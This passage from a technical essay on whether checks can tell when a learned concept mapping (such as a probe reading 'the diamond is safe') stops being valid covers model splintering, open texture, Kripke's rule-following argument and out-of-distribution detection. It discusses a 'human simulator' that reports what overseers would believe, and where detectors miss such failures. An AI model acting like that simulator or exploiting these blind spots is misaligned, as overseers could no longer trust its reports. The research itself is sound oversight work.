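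The kind of failure in the parable does happen, though. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues about his laboratory's classifier, which identified insects on microscope slides very accurately. His team had prepared the slides for different insects on different days, and the classifier was telling the insects apart by the size of the bubbles on the slides. This is also an anecdote, but a first-hand one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also cites a 2019 analysis by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in which an older type of image classifier identified horses by the copyright watermarks on the photos.

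Asking a person about borderline cases can fail to reveal that the training examples fit more than one concept. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines a system that was meant to learn what a tank is but learned brightness instead. To find the exact boundary, it shows the user meaningless pixel patterns of intermediate brightness. The user doesn't understand what is going on and answers "not a tank" each time. The system therefore sets a high brightness threshold for tanks, which refines the boundary of the wrong concept. It needed to notice that a second concept also fit the examples and show the user a picture that the two concepts classify differently.

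A commenter on the Arbital entry argued that a fairly capable reasoner could already predict what a person would answer when shown the two classifications, so the hard part is getting the system to care about that answer. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't rely on that prediction at every earlier step. Both points seem right. Today's language models can easily list rival readings of a set of labelled photos described in words, but doing the same for a mapping whose inputs are thousands of unlabelled activations is much harder.

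In Stuart Armstrong's example, an AI learns its goal from videos of happy humans. The training data fit "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" equally well. Many other goals would also fit, but Armstrong expects the simple ones to fall into two groups, goals about the people and goals about the recording. The direct translator and the human simulator differ in the same way. Armstrong would count it as a good success if the AI merely included "make humans happy" among its candidate goals, because it could then ask which goal was intended or act cautiously on both.

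Ambiguity doesn't imply that the mapping is wrong. If the network in the parable had happened to learn "tank", its answer about a tank under clouds would be correct, even though the training data didn't determine that answer. So an ambiguity detector raises false alarms when used to find invalid mappings. It also misses some invalid mappings, because all the concepts that the learner considers may agree and still be wrong.

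### How a more detailed model creates ambiguity

Armstrong's account of model splintering describes how a concept that worked well in one model becomes ambiguous in a better one. He writes a model as

M = {F, E, Q}

F is a set of features. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. In the ideal gas model, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q is the gas law.

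A refinement M* = {F*, E*, Q*} covers all the old model's environments and predicts at least as well. A function q maps each fine-grained environment in a subset E*₀ of E* to the coarse environment it belongs to. Every coarse environment has at least one fine-grained counterpart and usually many. For example, if we add a feature for the space that the molecules themselves take up, "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, and q maps all of these to the same coarse environment. Like τ in causal abstraction, q can be partial, because environments outside E*₀ have no counterpart in the old model.

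Now take a reward R, or any other concept, defined on the old model. Armstrong calls R* a refactoring of R if

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

Outside E*₀ this condition leaves R* completely free. He illustrates the problem with a factory that handles "rubes", which are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that glow. The old model records colour and texture, and R counts the red objects. The refined model also records shape and glow. If N counts the objects that have a feature, every function of the form

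R* = αN(red) + βN(smooth) + γN(cube) + δN(dark), with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

is a refactoring of R, and all of them agree as long as every object is a complete rube or a complete blegg. Suppose a red, dark cube with fur turns up. R* counts it as 1 − β of a rube, and nothing in the old data restricts β. One of Armstrong's examples has the weights −1 for red, 1 for cube and ½ each for smooth and dark. It gets the role of colour backwards and still matches every label in training, but it would count an otherwise ordinary rube that is painted blue as two rubes. The refinement has splintered the reward.

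Adding features to a model does not always cause splintering. If no mixed object ever reaches the factory, all the refactorings will continue to agree, however detailed the model becomes. Splintering also requires a wider set of environments, in which features that used to occur together no longer do.

Armstrong acknowledges a weakness in this definition. A function that counts every red object except a newly arrived one also matches all the old data. If such a function counted as a rival, every concept would splinter whenever a new object arrived, even an exact copy of an old one. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, those with a simple definition, but does not specify how simple the definition must be.

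A check that compares each version of a model only with the version before it can miss an ambiguity in the original training labels. Suppose that in training all red objects are cubes, and the system records only colour. It then moves to a wider environment, and later starts recording shape as well. At each step the natural way to continue is to count red objects, so neither step looks ambiguous. But the original labels fit "cube" as well as "red", and comparing the final model directly with the training environment would reveal this.

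Armstrong presents splintering as a way to restate and detect the problem of leaving the training distribution. One commenter thought the connection was weak. If a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is shown a white cat, it is outside its training distribution, but its features and internal model have not changed. The commenter saw leaving the distribution as something that happens to a system, and splintering as something a learning system does to itself. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since a remedy for one might work for the other. The commenter replied that prevention differs, because one can watch the environment for unusual inputs in the first case and restrict how the learning system updates itself in the second, but agreed that the remedies are similar once the harm has occurred.

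Armstrong's definition formally covers the white cat, because he counts moving to a larger set of environments with the same features as a refinement. The commenter is still right that the causes differ, and the difference matters in practice for concept mappings. If engineers retrain the vault's predictor and it then represents the diamond in new variables, the mapping that read the old variables could fail on an ordinary night, and a detector that compares the footage with past footage would miss the failure.

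### Concepts that leave a case open

When the furry red cube arrives, the factory's owner may know immediately what to do with it, perhaps because customers only care about the colour. Or the owner may have no answer, because the question has never come up and nothing in the idea of a rube settles it. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't spelled out from preferences that are underdefined. Further questions will reveal a preference only if the person already has one.

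Armstrong's historical example is honour. People in honour cultures may have seen it as a single, definite thing, but it turned out to combine reputation, chastity, personal integrity, a readiness for revenge and more. He expects the same to happen to happiness. A happy person today usually has friends, a sense of identity and continuous experience. Armstrong thinks there is no answer at present to whether a mind without a sense of identity would be happy, and that counting such a mind as happy would be a choice that people make. He thinks some cases remain clear, such as a statue of a happy person, which certainly doesn't count.

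The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. As *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains it, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagines a cat next door that you can see, touch and hear purring. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Nothing people have said about cats so far determines whether it is an extraordinary cat or a new species.

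Open texture differs from vagueness, at least as Waismann uses the words. "Tall" is vague, and we can fix that by agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. We can't write a similar rule for "cat", because we don't know in advance which cases its meaning will leave unsettled. Simon Blackburn's example, which Shapiro and Roberts quote, is "mother". The word caused little trouble while the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Once technology separates these roles, Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother.

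It is unclear whether a detector has any fact to find in such a case. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises Waismann's reasoning that, because we can't foresee every possible situation, no set of rules determines how to apply an empirical word in all of them. The premise is hard to dispute, but the inference is more doubtful because it assumes that a word applies only to the cases its users had in mind.

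Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke gave reasons to reject that assumption for words such as "gold". On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples we call gold. Another of Waismann's cases is a metal that passes every test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. On Putnam and Kripke's view, scientists could in principle discover whether this metal was gold. The question would have an answer even before they found it, so a detector that reported "no answer" would be wrong.

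Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this reply, but they point out its limits. It applies only in worlds sufficiently like ours, and it's unclear what makes a word's meaning depend on scientific discovery. Classification also depends on purpose, since cooks group tomatoes with lettuce while biologists group them with oranges. In the vault, the reply works fairly well for "diamond", which has a chemical structure to discover, and badly for "safe". Imagine a machine that vaporises the diamond each evening and rebuilds it from the same atoms each morning. We could know all the physics and still not know whether the diamond is safe at midnight. Most concepts people use to judge plans, such as happiness and consent, are like "safe" in this respect.

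The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The cat example does mix the two, since Waismann starts by asking whether one can be certain that there is a cat next door. The distinction is important for checking whether a translation still applies, because more evidence can help when people merely don't know whether the creature is a cat, but not when the word leaves the case open.

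If open texture is real, a detector could look for the gaps it leaves in a concept. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often shows up when something speakers took for granted stops being true, such as that cats don't come back from the dead or that one woman fills all three roles of a mother. A detector could track properties that have always occurred together and flag cases where they separate. This would find splintering in general, not just open texture, so someone would still need to ask people whether they have an answer about how the concept applies. The detector would also miss changes in properties that the system doesn't represent.

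### Whether there is ever a fact about what a concept means

Kripke's argument, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

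If so, you should answer 5 to be consistent with your past usage. Kripke calls the proposal crazy, but asks what fact about you shows that it is false. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Your past uses of "plus" are finite in number and fit quus as well as they fit addition.
2. If you meant addition, some fact must make this so, and it must single out addition from every alternative like quus.
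3. No fact about you does that.
4. Therefore there is no fact about which of them you meant.

The same reasoning would apply to "safe". For any new state, one can invent a concept that fits every past use of "safe" but gives the opposite answer in that state. If the conclusion held, no mapping would be valid or invalid on any new state, and a detector would have nothing to detect. This problem would affect every new state, whereas open texture affects only odd cases.

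Premise 1 is true, and it has a counterpart in machine learning, where infinitely many functions fit any finite training set. Premise 2 is more controversial. John McDowell thinks it rests on the mistaken idea that whatever is in your mind needs interpreting before it can determine which answers are right. Others accept that there must be a fact but hold that meaning addition is a basic fact, one we can't explain in terms of anything simpler. Kripke found this answer desperate because it leaves the fact mysterious, but several philosophers think he gave no good argument against it.

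Most attempts to refute premise 3 claim that you mean addition by "plus" because you are disposed to answer with the sum. But your dispositions don't cover all of addition, since some numbers are too large for any human brain to handle. They also include your mistakes. Someone who systematically forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and on the simple version of this theory, that is the correct answer for whatever she means by "plus".

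If "safe" meant whatever people are disposed to call safe when they see the footage, the human simulator would be right by definition, and a good fake on the pedestal would count as a safe diamond. Defenders of dispositional theories avoid this result by restricting the theory to normal conditions, such as the speaker being sober and rested. For the vault, the conditions would also have to include the person knowing about the fake. A worry raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that the conditions have to exclude every alternative like quus, and it's hard to see how they could do that without assuming what the speaker means.

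David Lewis suggested that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural property that fits their use. Quus is less natural than plus because its definition needs an extra "or". Lewis's proposal is close to Armstrong's restriction to natural refactorings, and to the preference for simple functions that makes machine learning work. Paul Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. A more practical objection for concept mappings is that naturalness rules out silly alternatives but gives little help in choosing between two sensible ones. It eliminates "safe until next Tuesday", but in the tank parable it favours brightness, which is a much simpler property than the presence of a tank.

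Kripke called the sceptical conclusion "insane and intolerable". The solution he attributes to Wittgenstein accepts that no fact determines what Jones means, but keeps the practice of saying that he means addition when his answers agree often enough with the community's. Critics reply that this depends on there being correct and incorrect ways to follow the community's own rules, which the sceptic denied. Agreement cannot be the missing fact either, because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the sceptical conclusion as covering social facts as well as mental ones.

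Engineers don't need to solve the quus problem. Quus gives no reason to flag one new state rather than another, so a check based on it would flag every new state, including the sum of 68 and 57. People overwhelmingly agree about such sums, and about most questions of whether a diamond is in a vault, but they disagree or hesitate about the vaporising machine. For practical purposes, a state is indeterminate if competent people who know all the relevant facts still have no settled answer. This tests whether people agree, not what the concept means, and it works only where people can understand the relevant facts.

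### What a flag should tell the person who receives it

A single score can't tell these cases apart, and the person who receives a flag has a different job in each.

A useful report on an unfamiliar state describes what is new and how it differs from the training cases. It also includes the mapping's answer, which may well be right, because omitting it would discard most of the system's information. For example, a guard who reads "The lighting has never been red before; the mapping returns 'safe'" can decide in seconds whether the red light matters.

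If there is evidence that the state is invalid, the system should withdraw the answer and give the evidence, for example that the predictor's internal state represents glass where the diamond should be. A check can only provide such evidence if it has information about the truth that doesn't depend on the mapping. Few checks have this, so engineers should be wary of labelling a flag "invalid" when it only measures something else.

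When a state is ambiguous, the system should ask the user which concept they meant and list the candidates. For example, it could ask, "The examples fit both 'tank' and 'sunny day', and this picture shows a tank under clouds. Which did you mean?" Someone who knows what the labels were for can usually answer, and the answer also settles many later cases. Asking "Is this a tank?" would settle this picture, but the user might never learn that the system had been confusing tanks with the weather.

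An indeterminate state calls for a decision. The system should describe the facts as fully as it can and make clear that the difficulty isn't a lack of data. It often can't identify such a state beforehand, because an indeterminate state can look just like an ambiguous one until people have tried to answer. Shapiro and Roberts list what a community can do next: rule on the case, let the word have two uses, or coin new terms, as with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Whoever has the authority to decide, the system should record the result as a new rule. If the result were added to the training data as another example of the old concept, the learner would try to fit the label to some feature of the state, and there may be no feature that explains it.

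## Out-of-distribution detection

Engineers can build an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector from ordinary data alone, which helps when nobody knows what the failures will look like. But the detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, and the mapping can be right on an unfamiliar input or wrong on a familiar one.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y differs between training and use. This distribution equals p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is how common an input is and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given that input, and either factor can change.

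In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the right label for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) lists added noise, typed characters in place of handwritten ones, and cartoons in place of photographs. The red emergency lights in the vault are another example. In semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes absent from training, so every label the system can give is wrong, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane.

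The relation between input and label, p(y|x), can also change. Once good fakes are in circulation, the same footage of a diamond on its pedestal is less likely to mean that the diamond is safe. A detector that only compares footage can't detect this change.

Researchers also separate near OOD, where the new classes resemble the training classes, from far OOD, where they don't, but they use these terms inconsistently. Li, Lu and colleagues treat both as semantic shift, while *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) equates far OOD with covariate shift. A rare example from the training distribution is an outlier but not OOD, though most detectors would give it a high score, as they would an OOD input.

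### How the main scores work

Most OOD detectors start from a trained classifier. The classifier's next-to-last layer produces a list of activations h, which this literature calls features. The last layer turns them into one number per class, the logits f₁ to f_K, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(f_c) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and a low value suggests that the input may be out of distribution. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a maximum of 0.98, while logits of 1, 1 and 0 give 0.42. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a simple baseline in 2016, and Li, Lu and colleagues still found it competitive in 2025.

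The softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so 15, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 1 and 0. The energy score also uses their overall size. It is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

which is about −5 for the smaller set and −15 for the larger. Higher energy is more suspect, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce small logits.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the activations. For each class c, the engineer computes the average μ_c of the training activations, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the activations vary around their averages. The distance from a new h to class c is

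d_c(h) = √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)],

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each direction in units of its normal variation.

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to the closest training example, or to the k-th closest, which is less sensitive to a single odd example. It doesn't use averages or covariances, and it works even when the training activations don't form ellipses. However, it requires storing training activations, and it depends on the units in which we measure each activation.

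The last score comes from a generative model, which is trained to assign a probability density to every input. The detector flags a new input if its density is low. This score appears to be the most principled of the five, and its failures are the best documented.

Suppose a network has two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 100 and 1. Take the two new points (15, 0) and (0, 5). In ordinary distance, (0, 5) is much nearer the average, at 5 units against 15. Their Mahalanobis distances are

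√(15²/100) = 1.5 and √(5²/1) = 5,

so the detector flags the nearer point. This makes sense, because a value of 15 is common for h₁, while a value of 5 almost never occurs for h₂. The other two scores agree. With 1,000 training examples, the nearest neighbour of (15, 0) would typically be about 0.2 units away and that of (0, 5) between 2 and 3 units away. The density is about 87,000 times higher at (15, 0).

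Suppose a probe reads "the diamond is safe" from h₁ alone. At (0, 5), h₁ has its average value, so the probe gives the same answer as in many tested states. The detector flags this point only because of h₂, which the probe ignores, so the flag isn't evidence about the mapping. The other point is riskier because its h₁ is further from average than in about 87% of training states, and the detector would not flag it.

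For a probe with weight vector w, one can instead measure distance along the direction that the probe uses:

|w·(h − μ)| / √(wᵀΣw)

This gives 1.5 for (15, 0) and 0 for (0, 5), which reverses the ranking. However, an unusual h₂ might indicate that the meaning of h₁ has changed, as it would if h₂ represented glass on the pedestal, and the new score would miss that. Choosing between the two distances requires some idea of how the mapping will fail.

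### From unfamiliar to unreliable

The case for using OOD detection as a check on a concept mapping is an argument with two premises.

1. People have tested the mapping on a set of states, and it was right there.
2. This new state is far from all of them.
3. Therefore the mapping may fail here.

Tests of the mapping give little support to its answers in states they didn't cover, and that can be reason enough to ask a human. But this doesn't show that the mapping is likely to fail in those states, or even that it is more likely to fail there than elsewhere. To conclude that it is more likely to fail there, we also need to assume that errors become more common with distance from the tested states.

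No amount of ordinary data can establish this premise. *Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting when a dynamic system becomes unstable, proves this for its own setting. If enough of the deployment conditions lie outside the tested ones, there are two systems that behave identically in every tested condition, but only one meets the required standard in deployment. All the data would look the same for both, so a test that raises a false alarm on the good system 5% of the time can catch the bad one at most 5% of the time.

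A translation can stay valid in states far from the training data. The direct translator, which looks up the diamond's coordinates in the AI's model, would still be right if somebody moved the pedestal to a corner of the vault where it had never stood. Engineers also build networks to handle covariate shift, such as image classifiers whose answer doesn't change when an object moves across the picture. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that the better this works, the less you can tell from the classifier's output that a shift has occurred.

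They also found that training a model to flag unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate. They trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one with outlier exposure, which adds images from outside the training classes and trains the model to give maximally uncertain predictions on them. The second model was better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy under covariate shift, where known classes appear in unfamiliar-looking images, fell by more than 10%.

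Li, Lu and colleagues give an example of a state that is near but invalid. They trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not rewarded the network for learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Similarly, a network trained only to tell a full pedestal from an empty one would not be rewarded for learning the difference between diamond and glass.

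### Foreign images with high likelihoods

One objection is that generative models can assign higher likelihood to foreign data than to their own training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of dogs, ships, trucks and the like, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Glow needed 3.464 bits for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 for house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average house number was more probable by about 3,300 bits, a factor of 2 to the power 3,300.

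A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other types of generative model behaved the same way. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the effect in a simplified version of Glow using the means and variances of the pixels and the curvature of the model's density.

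A common reply is that an unusually high likelihood can also suggest that an input is out of distribution. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it, so a point at the centre is very unusual. A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is far from the average in either direction. It would flag the house numbers, but not foreign data whose likelihood is about average.

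Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is one of principle, so replacing these 2018 models with better ones would not remove it. In their one-variable example, ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data have the same variance but mean 2. The model is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean. The most accurate setting is 0, and using the model's likelihoods as scores then gives an AUROC of 0.86. Pushing the mean towards minus infinity makes the model fit the data terribly, but raises its AUROC to 0.92, because smaller numbers now always get higher likelihoods. They found the same conflict in a mixture of normal distributions fitted to a real network's activations, where worsening the fit steadily improved detection. The Diffusion Transformer, a much more modern image generator, also failed when they used its training loss as a score.

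### Density depends on the description

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that would remain even if we knew the true density exactly. A density is a probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when we describe the same objects in different units. If f is an invertible change of description, then in one dimension

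p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

If a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and the side length x has density 2x, small cubes appear to be anomalies. But we could instead record the face area x² or the volume x³ without gaining or losing information.

| Description | Density | Small cube (x = 0.1) | Large cube (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Face area x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
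| Volume x³ | 2/(3x) | 6.7 | 0.74 |

Face area is uniformly distributed, so no cube is more anomalous than any other by that measure. If the cubes are described by volume instead, the large ones are anomalous. The cubes are the same in every row, so the different results come from the choice of description.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this is general. For a continuous variable with positive density, some invertible description gives every point any chosen density, within mild limits. In two or more dimensions, an invertible description can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they also use densities.

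The objection that nobody uses perverse descriptions in practice is partly right. The existence of a bad description doesn't show that ours is bad, and activations aren't arbitrary, because training has shaped them for a task. But the engineer still needs evidence that distance or density in those activations corresponds to something people care about, and a good fit to the training data isn't evidence of that.

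A better reply is to compare two densities. We choose a background distribution that describes how anomalies would look and score each point by p(x) divided by the background density. A change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If faulty machines make cubes of every side length equally often, the ratio is 2x in all three rows, and small cubes are suspect. If faulty machines mostly make large cubes, with density 3x², the ratio is 2/(3x), and large cubes are suspect. The score therefore depends on a guess about what anomalies are like, and for the vault we would have to guess the distribution of burglaries no one has thought of.

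Language models work with discrete tokens, which have probabilities rather than densities, so an invertible relabelling doesn't change the probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar problem arises from the choice of how to divide text into tokens.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used learning theory to study whether a better detector could avoid these problems. The learner gets examples only from the ordinary distribution. Detection is learnable if, for every pair of ordinary and foreign distributions under consideration, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest error that any available detector could achieve as the number of examples grows.

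Write R_in(c) for the error of a detector c on ordinary data and R_out(c) for its error on foreign data. Let α, which can be anything from 0 up to 1, be the share of foreign data. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable only if

min [(1 − α)R_in(c) + αR_out(c)] = (1 − α) min R_in(c) + α min R_out(c)

where each minimum is over all available detectors (strictly, it is an infimum). The left side is the best that one detector can do at both jobs. The right side is the best that two specialists could do, one for each job. For a single pair of distributions, this condition is also sufficient.

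The equality fails when the distributions of ordinary and foreign data overlap, if one available detector makes no errors on ordinary data and another makes none on foreign data. Suppose a fake and a real diamond sometimes produce identical footage. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ordinary footage, and one that flags everything makes no errors on fakes, so the right side is 0. But no detector can both accept and flag the same footage, so every detector makes some errors and the left side is greater than 0. Since some pairs of distributions overlap, no learner can succeed on all pairs, except in the trivial case where every available detector separates ordinary from foreign data in the same way.

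Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Detection remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

- for every input, some available detector would flag it;
- some available detector accepts infinitely many inputs;
- the set of available detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can label in every possible way.

The last condition is surprising because a finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable. It doesn't help here because out-of-distribution data could appear in any gap between the training examples.

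There are positive results too. For fully connected neural networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when there are finitely many possible inputs. If the ordinary data can come from only finitely many distributions, and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each ordinary distribution, a single detector is nearly the best possible both at accepting it and at flagging every foreign distribution that could accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect a universal detector, but that detection can work when foreign images clearly differ from ordinary ones in content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, proves similar results for AUROC.

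Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reply that the results are less discouraging under a weaker definition of learning. Fang and colleagues require a single limit on the number of examples that works for every distribution, while Garov and Chaudhuri also consider learners that may need more examples for some distributions than for others.

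| What we assume about ordinary and foreign data | Learnable if the number of examples may vary | Learnable with one fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a bounded size |
| They don't overlap, and at least one has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a bounded size |
| They don't overlap, and the ordinary region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
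| As above, and the ordinary data have a density | Yes | No |

The method behind the second row is a nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold set at τ. It accepts any point within τ of a training example and flags the rest. If all foreign data are more than τ away from all ordinary data, every point it accepts must be ordinary, so it never misses a foreign point. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the ordinary region.

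The guarantee depends on knowing that the gap exists and how large it is. No gap separates footage of a good fake from footage of a real diamond. The predictor's internal states in the two cases may have a gap between them, but we can't use the theorem to find out.

### The charge that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the standard detectors don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Activation-based detectors measure whether the input is far from the training data in the features the classifier happened to learn, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to choose.

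To test activation-based detectors, they trained a linear classifier on both ordinary and foreign activations, though a real detector would never have the foreign ones. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes, from the harder foreign images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better. Keeping only the most useful directions in the activations raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing which foreign inputs to expect.

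A classifier trained on ImageNet is unsure about photos that contain several objects, such as a desk with a lamp and a cup, although they come from the training distribution. Logit-based detectors separated these photos from images outside that distribution with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about photos of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary photos. Detectors also did poorly with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a setting that accepted 95% of ordinary sentence pairs, they missed over 90% of the examples from two other collections.

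Some of these failures matter less for a concept mapping than for OOD detection. Flagging a photo with two objects is a false alarm if the aim is to find foreign images, but it makes sense to pass such a photo to a human, since the question "which object is this?" has no single answer. SNLI, one of the two language collections, poses the same task with the same three labels, so a model that fails to flag it may well be giving right answers. But confidently misreading striped textures is as bad for a concept mapping as it is for OOD detection.

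Li, Lu and colleagues review the popular remedies and find that none removes the basic mismatch. Combining activations and logits helps on some datasets but not others. Ensembles and other ways of measuring uncertainty about the model itself (covered in the next section) become less useful for OOD detection as ordinary data accumulate. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble what turns up later. In their test, a model trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Larger models trained on more data do better, but even the largest they tested had more than 5% error that no activation-based score could remove.

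### Recent results for images

Researchers mostly compare detectors on OpenOOD, a shared benchmark. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and includes a test in which the detector must accept ordinary classes under covariate shift while flagging new ones. This test is closer to what a concept mapping needs. A common measure is FPR@95, the share of foreign inputs that a detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

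Results from autumn 2026 depend heavily on the test images. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the maximum softmax probability of a modern classifier, ConvNeXtV2-B, had an average AUROC of 89.4% over five foreign collections and missed 38.7% of foreign images. Using the largest logit instead raised the AUROC to 90.3% and lowered the misses to 30.6%. The largest logit missed only 6% of plant photos from iNaturalist, but 53% of images from SSB-hard, a near-OOD collection. The paper attributes an inflated gain in OOD detection to dataset identity, meaning that a detector can score well by recognising which collection a photo came from, without being any better at recognising new kinds of object.

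*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images, which should make that shortcut harder. All 21 detectors it tested missed at least 64.4% of the foreign images on every classifier. Detectors from the Mahalanobis family were the best, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every classifier. The paper also reports that cleaning 11 older test collections cut the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%, so the older figures overstated how often detectors failed on those collections.

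If the 100 invalid states among the million in the earlier example were as hard to detect as these images, the best detector would catch about 36 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

### Recent results for language models

The usual scores don't transfer directly to language models. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that most of them assume a classifier, while a language model generates text one token at a time and has no fixed set of classes for the whole input. It gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe. Its method combines information from the individual tokens into one score for the text, which improved detection in summarisation and translation. A study of the LLaMA family of language models, described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), found that fine-tuning on in-distribution data can also improve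 detection.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each next-token prediction as a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the classes. This lets them use OOD scores, with some modifications, to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact. The detectors need no training and only one sample of the model's output, and they reached strong accuracy on reasoning tasks, where earlier hallucination detectors had been less effective. This method comes closer to checking validity than most of the work above, because the researchers grade the scores by whether the output is wrong rather than where the input came from.

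To detect when a concept probe is out of distribution, engineers can compare a language model's activations on a new prompt with its activations on the probe's labelled examples. The model's own training distribution is the wrong reference because it covers almost every kind of text, so a prompt can be familiar to the model and still be unlike any of the probe's training examples. On the truth probes described earlier, such a detector might flag sycophantic answers as unfamiliar, but it would also have to avoid flagging the other kinds of truth on which those probes worked well.

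## Uncertainty estimation and disagreement between hypotheses

A distance-based detector uses only the inputs and ignores the labels, which rule out some mappings but not others. Another way to check a mapping is to keep every mapping that fits the labels and flag the states on which they disagree. This check could handle two vault cases that an unfamiliarity detector gets wrong. Under the red emergency lights, every remaining mapping may still return "safe", so the check raises no alarm. With a good fake on the pedestal, the direct translator and the human simulator give opposite answers, so the check flags the state, provided it compares both mappings.

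### Missing evidence and randomness

Disagreement between mappings measures epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence would remove, and not randomness in the outcome itself. Suppose two mappings each estimate the probability that the diamond will be in the vault tonight. In one state, a guard will toss a coin to decide whether to send it to the bank, and both mappings return 0.5. In another state, one mapping returns 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is 0.5 in both states, so a score based on the average can't distinguish them.

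The usual way to separate them uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a probability p leaves us:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

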